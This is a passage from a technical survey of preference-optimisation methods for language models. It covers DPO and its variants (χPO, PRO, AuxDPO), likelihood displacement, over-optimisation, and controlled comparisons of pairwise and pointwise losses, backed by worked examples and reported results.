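Soft Policy Optimization, like DRO, can train on responses from almost any source. Cohen and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. In one run, half the data were new responses and half were stored correct solutions from the reference policy, earlier training runs, a 70-billion-parameter model and people. This run solved more problems within ten attempts than one trained only on new responses, and both beat PPO. On a single attempt, however, PPO solved 8.4% of problems, compared with 6.3% for the mixed run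 and 6.0% for the run with only new responses. PPO had quickly settled on one solution per problem, which helps the first attempt but makes the other nine nearly redundant. Soft Policy Optimization trained about 85% faster, because it could update the copies of the model that generate responses every ten batches instead of after each one.

A further test gives better evidence for token-level credit than DQO's step rewards do. Cohen and colleagues searched correct solutions for tokens where the reference policy's chance of success changed sharply, and estimated that chance from ten continuations at each point. Training the intermediate values $Q_t$ towards these estimates significantly improved results, whereas adding the same continuations as ordinary training data, without the intermediate targets, made no difference. Unlike partial credit for wrong solutions, these targets agree with the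 optimal policy, because the soft value at each point depends on exactly this chance of success.

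## Where the guarantees fail in practice

The uniqueness theorems for DRO, CoPG and AGRO, and the corresponding result for DPO, require three conditions. The data must cover every response that the reference policy can produce, the model must be able to represent $\pi^*$, and the loss must be an exact average, which takes unlimited samples. Language model training does not meet these conditions. A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt and one label per pair. With only one label, every preference looks certain, so DPO's target is infinite.

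### Responses missing from the data

If we add a fourth response with a reward of 0 to the three-response problem and keep $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives the new response a probability of 0.005. Suppose the dataset contains unlimited comparisons among the first three responses and never includes the fourth. The data then fix the ratios between the first three probabilities, but the fourth can take any share of the total.

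| Unseen response | Best | Middle | Worst seen | CoPG loss | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.702 | 0.258 | 0.035 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.529 | 0.195 | 0.026 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.29 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.99 | −0.26 |

DPO's loss is also the same in all three rows. DRO's value network can fit any of them. In the last row, it does so by learning a value of 3.13 instead of the true 1.98. If $V$ were known exactly, each seen response would have an absolute target, and the unseen response would get the remaining probability.

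Training does move in this unconstrained direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three choices at each step. The network first learned to imitate one sequence, and was then trained on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and substantial probability moved to sequences that were not in the data.

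The KL penalty in the original objective would rule out the last row of the table, but an offline loss penalises only the log-ratios of stored responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods do worse than online ones because of this off-policy regularisation, and proposes importance sampling as a correction. HyPO, a hybrid method described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, is another option. It applies DPO's loss to stored pairs and estimates the KL penalty from new responses, which need no labels.

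However, a penalty cannot supply information that is missing from the data. In the four-response example, adding a very small KL penalty to DPO's loss would select the policy that gives the unseen response a probability of 0.33. That is much safer than 0.9 but still far above 0.005, because nothing in the data shows that the response is bad.

### χ²-regularised preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for offline data even when it is computed exactly. A reward learned from reference samples is least reliable on responses that the reference rarely produces. They measure a policy's exposure to such errors by its coverage coefficient,

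$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ of a million, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 13.8. At $\beta=0.1$ the KL penalty is then 1.4 units of reward, which a moderate overestimate of that response's quality could outweigh. The χ² divergence, by contrast, grows in proportion to $C(\pi)$.

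Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), uses both divergences. Write $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a response's probability ratio. The regulariser is the average of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over the reference policy's responses, and its derivative gives a new consistency equation:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The constant cancels between two responses, as $V$ does in DPO. The loss is therefore DPO's with $\log z$ replaced by $\phi(z)=z+\log z$:

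$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{clip}\,[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where the clipping keeps the difference within a range set by the largest possible reward. The extra $z$ matters most for responses whose probability has risen a lot. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. With χPO's regulariser, the limit is about 9 times.

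An example from Huang and colleagues shows why the limit helps. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time, and gives each of two rare responses with a probability of 1 in 2,000. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. All other responses are worth 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains neither rare response about 14% of the time, and the learner may then mistake the worthless one for the better one. If it does, DPO with $\beta=0.05$ would give the worthless response a probability of 96%, while χPO would give it 0.5% and the decent response 99%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would also prevent this, with DPO giving the decent response 91%, but a larger $\beta$ also keeps the policy from using what the data do show. With the best $\beta$ for each method, Huang and colleagues find that DPO's error shrinks exponentially more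 slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows.

Their guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy $\tilde\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with $\beta$ tuned for the comparison, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of that of $\tilde\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\tilde\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $V_{\max}$ a bound on differences in implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the model can represent. Only the coverage of $\tilde\pi$ matters, so χPO competes with every policy that the data cover well. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$.

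The guarantee still requires Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a model that can represent the regularised optimum. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 when the largest reward is 5, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for general preferences, which may include cycles.

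χPO mainly protects against responses that are missing because they are rare. In the first four-response example, the missing response has a reference probability of one quarter, and χPO's loss would also allow it almost any probability. Sampling from the reference would soon produce that response, but a dataset written by people or by another model might never include it.

In experiments on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with a baseline:

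| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are indistinguishable at their best settings, but χPO tolerates a poor choice of $\beta$ or too much training far better. Part of the difference arises because $\phi$ changes twice as fast as the logarithm near the reference, so χPO regularises about twice as strongly as DPO at the same $\beta$. That factor of two cannot explain the results at $\beta = 0.005$, a tenth of the usual value, where DPO collapses and χPO still works.

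### When preferred responses become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that reduces a pairwise loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

Some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses is normal. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative for any policy other than the reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its samples. Displacement can occur even at the exact optimum. In the three-response problem, if pairs come from the reference and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the average log-probability of the preferred responses is 0.24 lower under $\pi^*$ than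 under the reference.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain the lost probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested this in a minimal setting, with one-token answers to prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten such prompts, measured when the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

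| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

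DPO can raise the probability of an answer opposite to the preferred one because of how a model computes token probabilities. The model represents the text so far as a vector and multiplies this by a fixed vector for each token to get the token's logit. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, if each vector were a single number, "Never" might be −2, "No" −1 and "Yes" +1. When "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is +1, so a unit step changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. When two answers are close in meaning, subtracting their vectors cancels much of what they share, so the update may not favour that shared meaning.

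For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They add up the vectors at each position of a response, calling the sums $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

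"Unintentional Unalignment" shows that likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls during training, can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests after it is trained to refuse them. The experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per request and was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and scores from a reward model determined which was preferred. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The drops were similar on held-out requests. Because the models were trained on their own responses, the results also show that sampling training data from the initial model does not prevent displacement.

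Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the decline, but raised refusal rates less. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer could get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

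Displacement is also risky for reasoning tasks, as the comparison of DPO with NCA suggested. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning.

Squared losses on scored pairs share the problem. The analysis by Razin and colleagues covers any loss that is convex in the difference between two log-probabilities and initially favours a larger gap. IPO and REBEL are among their examples, and CoPG's loss has the same form when the two scores differ. A finite target limits how long training widens the gap, but it does not fix either probability, and in their experiments IPO gave results similar to DPO's. One advantage of scores is that two refusals with equal scores have a target margin of zero, so CoPG would not separate them, whereas DPO must. Nobody appears to have repeated the safety experiment with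 scored pairs.

### Fixing the level of the probabilities

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the missing constraint to one part of DPO's loss. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $u=\beta\Delta$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. Because $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$, the expected loss for the pair splits into

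$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,u+D(u)+\log 2,$$

where $D(u)$ is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(u)$. The first term contains all the feedback. Averaged over pairs, it raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to how far its win rate exceeds one half. The second term, $D(u)$, is a regulariser that pulls the two implicit rewards together and needs no preference label.

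Since $D(u)$ needs no label, it could include every possible pair of responses, which would constrain the probabilities of seen responses relative to unseen ones. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the recorded pairs, so the probabilities of the seen responses can still rise or fall together. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, any optimum changes the probabilities of all unseen responses by the same factor. The factor is larger for responses with above-average feedback and smaller for those with below-average feedback.

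Summing over all responses is impossible, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) treats everything outside the labelled data as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. In a language model, each long response has a tiny probability, so the log-ratio of the hyper response stays close to zero. In effect, PRO penalises each labelled response for moving away from its own reference probability. For ranked pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with added comparisons between each labelled response and "anything else", all recorded as ties.

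For a single pair in which everybody prefers the same response, DPO has no finite optimum and does not determine the absolute level of the implicit rewards. If PRO's regulariser puts half its weight on the two responses and half on the rest, the implicit rewards settle at about +0.53 for the preferred response and −0.53 for the other. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response becomes about 200 times as likely as under the reference model, and the other about 1/200 as likely.

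The same decomposition lets PRO use single ratings and numerical scores. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and took each method's best results over a range of $\beta$. With ranked pairs, PRO scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, and DPO scored 18.4%. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO scored 19.2%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed steady.

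PRO adds a parameter, $\alpha$, that sets the strength of the regulariser, and an optimum exists only if $\alpha$ is large enough. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses, raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 increased PRO's win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%. Raising $\beta$ instead did not help.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that maintains the total length-normalised probability of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, so lowering one has to raise the other. With this term, the likelihood of preferred responses stayed about the same throughout DPO training. In SimPO, the term mainly lowered the likelihood of rejected responses further, without making preferred ones less likely.

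The paper also found that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the decline. The probabilities of most tokens in the preferred responses change little, which helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making those responses less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by changing the divergence, as χPO does.

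### Models that cannot represent the optimum

DPO cannot recover $\pi^*$ if the model cannot represent it, even with unlimited data on every response. The derivation of DPO assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, but a network's parameters affect many responses at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines this case. A network can express only a limited set of implicit rewards, which usually doesn't include the true rewards. DPO then finds the member of the set whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The mix of comparisons therefore affects the result, even if every comparison is accurate.

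They give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. Their rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards by $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta=1/\beta$. This correctly makes the middle response more likely than the worst, but it also lowers the probability of the best. The table shows the result at $\beta=2$ for different mixes of data.

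| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middle against worst | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons best against middle | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| Exact maximum of the KL-regularised objective | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.13 |

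In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference, even with accurate Bradley–Terry preferences, full coverage and perfect optimisation. CoPG would reach the same policy from these data, because its squared loss is also zero at $\theta=1/\beta$. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model avoids this outcome because its objective starts at the reference's average reward. The KL penalty is never negative, so any policy that improves the objective must have at least that average reward.

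The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response. The corrections absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty keeps them from absorbing the whole reward by pushing the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ towards zero, so that the corrections would not change a policy-gradient step from the reference. In the example, this condition makes the corrections for the best and middle responses equal. Corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 leave implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can express with $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=2$, this is −0.25, close to the exact optimum of −0.33.

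Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The theory may not explain AuxDPO's gain. The analysis holds for large $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference. A language model also has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent, and only corrections of zero would satisfy AuxDPO's condition exactly. If so, AuxDPO works because its penalty for violating the condition is soft, and its behaviour depends on the penalty's strength.

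### Over-optimisation

The quality of a model's responses can start to fall long before a direct method reaches the minimum of its loss. Researchers first measured this pattern in reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised responses against it, and tracked the gold score. Too much optimisation against the second model lowered the gold score.

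Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve in direct methods, which have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell. At small $\beta$, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO was less affected than DPO and SLiC, and declined little or not at all at 6.9 billion parameters.

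With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fitted the win rates to the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support a hump more than this particular formula. Penalising length did not remove the hump. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward at ranking responses predicted the win rate, so developers have to judge new responses to know when to stop, as with CoPG.

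Reinforcement learning and offline DPO produce similar curves for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores each new response, and the policy learns to produce the ones that the reward model overrates. The score rises while quality falls, and a better reward model would help. Offline DPO has no independent scorer for new responses. The implicit reward of an unseen response rises whenever the policy makes that response more likely, and the policy drifts where the data do not constrain it. Broader data coverage or a constraint on the level of the probabilities would help.

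Offline CoPG can suffer from both problems, but only partly from the first. If a reward model overrates a stored response, CoPG raises that response's probability accordingly. But training cannot uncover further errors in the reward model, because offline CoPG does not score new responses from the policy. Online CoPG, which is equivalent to RLOO, does score them, so it can uncover more errors.

An explicit preference model can still help a direct method. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found in controlled experiments that a key reason iterative DPO usually beats offline DPO is the separate preference model that supplies its labels. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then trains the policy on the model's preference probabilities instead of hard labels. Zhang proves a tighter bound on generalisation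 error for DP3O than for DPO with hard labels, because the probabilities are less noisy. The preference model never scores the policy's new responses, so training cannot find and reinforce new responses that the model overrates.

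## Controlled comparisons of the objectives

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats the older ones. In the papers that introduced them, KTO did at least as well as DPO, DRO beat KTO, and CoPG beat both DPO and IPO. These results are hard to combine because each group tunes, trains, selects and judges its models differently.

Tuning alone can determine the result of a comparison, since the best $\beta$ for one method varies widely between tasks. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found that DPO worked best at $\beta=0.003$ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chat data, at 0.05 for a smaller Llama model trained on TL;DR, and at 0.1 for a Qwen model trained on mathematics. Running an older method at its default setting can therefore make a new one look better than it is. *Mechanistic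 Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) lists a single setting for each of its five methods. Its learning rate for KTO is a tenth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend, and its maximum length is 1,024 tokens for SimPO but 512 for DPO and KTO.

The supervised stage can matter more than the loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues increased the supervised data from 3% to 5% of a public dataset, the final models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 more than doubled. The choice of checkpoint also affects results, because quality often rises and then falls during training. Richemond and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best against the starting model, and Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four.

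The same model can get very different scores from different judges. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one DPO model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 83% when judged by an older version of GPT-4 and a little over 60% when judged by GPT-4o.

### Eight losses in one set-up

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed most of these differences by training eight losses on the same data from the same starting models. Write $s$ for the score that a policy gives a response, such as the log-ratio in DPO. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, while a pointwise loss has separate terms for the winner and the loser:

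$$\text{pairwise: }-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big),\qquad\text{pointwise: }-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

DPO, IPO, SimPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are pairwise. NCA, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) count as pointwise, although Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term. ORPO and ASFT have no reference policy. Both score a response by its log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the response's length-normalised probability, so they differ only in that ORPO compares the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and ASFT does not.

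The main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model received supervised training on UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, and then one pass of training on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with several learning rates, and reported the best result. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, which have known answers and so need no judge. The table gives win rates for the Llama models, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

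| Method | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
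| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, each of the four pairwise losses beat every one of the four pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2, and the average gap was 5.1 points. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and none gives a larger gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same was true on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, for which a different model, Kimi K2.5, was the judge. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point. In a summarisation test on TL;DR, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%.

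The order within the pairwise group means little. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on the larger Llama model, but only because of one very good run. If we average each method's three best settings instead, IPO leads with 27.1% and ORPO comes last of the four with 25.7%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose the settings, so the best scores on that benchmark are somewhat inflated for every method.

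On mathematics, the pairwise losses led by an average of 0.8 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the two groups' scores overlapped, and by 1.5 points with the larger model. Preference training of either kind raised the larger model's accuracy by 7 to 8 points over supervised training, so the choice between these losses accounts for a fairly small part of the total gain.

Chen, He and colleagues found that NCA greatly improved a model's reasoning on UltraInteract data, while DPO barely helped. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used the mathematics portion of the same dataset and tuned both methods, DPO performed better at both model sizes. The base models and tests also differed, so tuning may not fully explain the different results, but NCA's large advantage is not a general property of the two losses.

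### What one-stage methods were missing

ORPO and ASFT were originally one-stage methods, which train on the supervised loss plus a preference loss, and neither had a $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues changed this in two steps.

Moving supervised training into a separate first stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% on the same test. ASFT's score rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage as well made both methods perform worse than with one stage.

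The researchers then multiplied the log-odds by an adjustable $\beta$. In the main Llama 8B set-up, tuning $\beta$ added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. In the 2025 workshop abstract, Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute these gains to the supervised stage and $\beta$ together, and say that the two methods then match DPO. According to the full paper, however, the gains came from tuning $\beta$ after the supervised stage was already in place. ORPO matched DPO, but ASFT remained six points behind.

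On TL;DR, tuning $\beta$ improved ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Without $\beta$, ASFT would have appeared far worse than ORPO at summarising, mostly because the parameter was missing.

The extra stage can be short, since supervised training on 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 examples, gave nearly the same final quality as training on all of it.

### Pairwise losses and prompt-specific biases

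Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss compares responses matters more than which formula it uses to score them. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, several of these losses, including IPO, NCA and Cal-DPO, update the policy in the same direction as DPO. The same is true at the first step for any $\beta$, because the policy still equals the reference and every log-ratio is zero. Pairwise and pointwise losses that use log-ratios therefore diverge only as the scores grow.

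The clearest evidence comes from using the same score in both kinds of loss. With the AlphaPO score, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 31.6% on mathematics with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. With a score derived from the forward KL divergence, $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, it averaged 28.4% and 27.5%. The pairwise loss did better both times, but the forward-KL score with a pairwise loss still did worse than NCA, which uses a pointwise loss. A poor score can therefore matter more than the pairing, so the conclusion that pairing matters more holds mainly for choices among log-ratios, log-probabilities and log-odds.

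Their explanation for the gap is that pointwise losses also train the model to correct prompt-specific biases. A bias here is a tendency to score all the responses to one prompt high or low. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a policy gives the winner a score of 3 and the loser a score of 1. Subtracting 2 from both leaves their order and the gap unchanged, yet it affects the two losses very differently:

| Scores of winner and loser | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
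|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss rewards the model for making this shift on every prompt that needs it, which uses capacity that could go towards ranking.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. Each of 2,000 examples had a prompt and two responses. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses for half the prompts. They then trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Without the bias, all the losses ranked responses equally well. With the bias, the pairwise losses did better on networks of intermediate size, while networks with more than four hidden units learned the task with any loss.

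Results from the real models only partly support the explanation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as predicted, but the results for the smaller model were mixed. The theory is also hard to refute with a few model sizes, because it predicts no gap when a model is too weak or too strong for its task, and nobody knows in advance where a given model falls. The plain-language ICML 2026 summary of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* accordingly describes the advantage as largest on tasks of medium difficulty. If that is right, the advantage should shrink again in models much larger than 14 billion parameters, which the study did not test.

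### Would DRO have the same weakness?

The study did not include DRO, but the form of DRO's loss suggests that a good value network would compensate for these biases. DRO squares the error $r-V(x)-\beta\ell$. If the log-ratios of all responses to a prompt rise by the same amount $\varepsilon$, lowering $V(x)$ by $\beta\varepsilon$ leaves every error unchanged. With the best possible $V$, DRO's loss is a quarter of CoPG's, so such shifts don't affect it, just as they don't affect a pairwise loss. No experiment appears to have tested this inference.

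In practice, the value network still has to learn the shift for each prompt. With only one response per prompt, it cannot easily distinguish a shift from an unusually good or bad response. KTO should be more vulnerable to these shifts, because its batch-wide reference point cannot correct for a bias that differs between prompts.

Pointwise losses may still be useful. They set a level for each response, which uses model capacity but can also stop the preferred and rejected responses from becoming less likely together. NCA was designed to prevent this joint decline.

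### Why fresh responses help

The study trained models with all eight losses on a fixed dataset. Two studies from 2024 examined how much a model gains from training on its own new responses. The gain is surprising when the labels come from a preference model, because that model was trained on the same comparisons that an offline method would use directly, and generating more responses adds no new human judgements.

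*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same IPO loss, so that only the source of the responses differed. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled the original data. A 770-million-parameter preference model trained on those labels then supplied the feedback for online training. On all four tasks (summarisation, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness), online training reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers searched over many settings for the offline method but used only one online, so poor tuning of the offline baseline does not explain the result.

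They then tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of response | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on the chat task |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the supervised model |
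| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs better but wrote worse responses |
| Pairwise losses do not suit offline training | Use supervised training on the winner of each pair | The gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The models are too small | Increase the policy to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

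The shuffling test is the most informative. A loss over a fixed dataset has the same minimum whatever the order of the examples, so the order could matter only because training stopped far from that minimum. In the online run, each pair arrived when the policy was likely to produce such responses. After shuffling, many pairs arrived too early or too late to correct what the policy was doing. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses only need to come from roughly the current policy.

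Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs from two later policies were less useful, even though their responses were better. In an offline dataset, similarity to the starting model's outputs may therefore matter more than response quality.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when training needs fresh responses from the current policy. They found that old data are nearly as good as new if the reference policy already produces the best responses often. If it rarely does, training has to shift a lot of probability towards those responses, and fresh data help.

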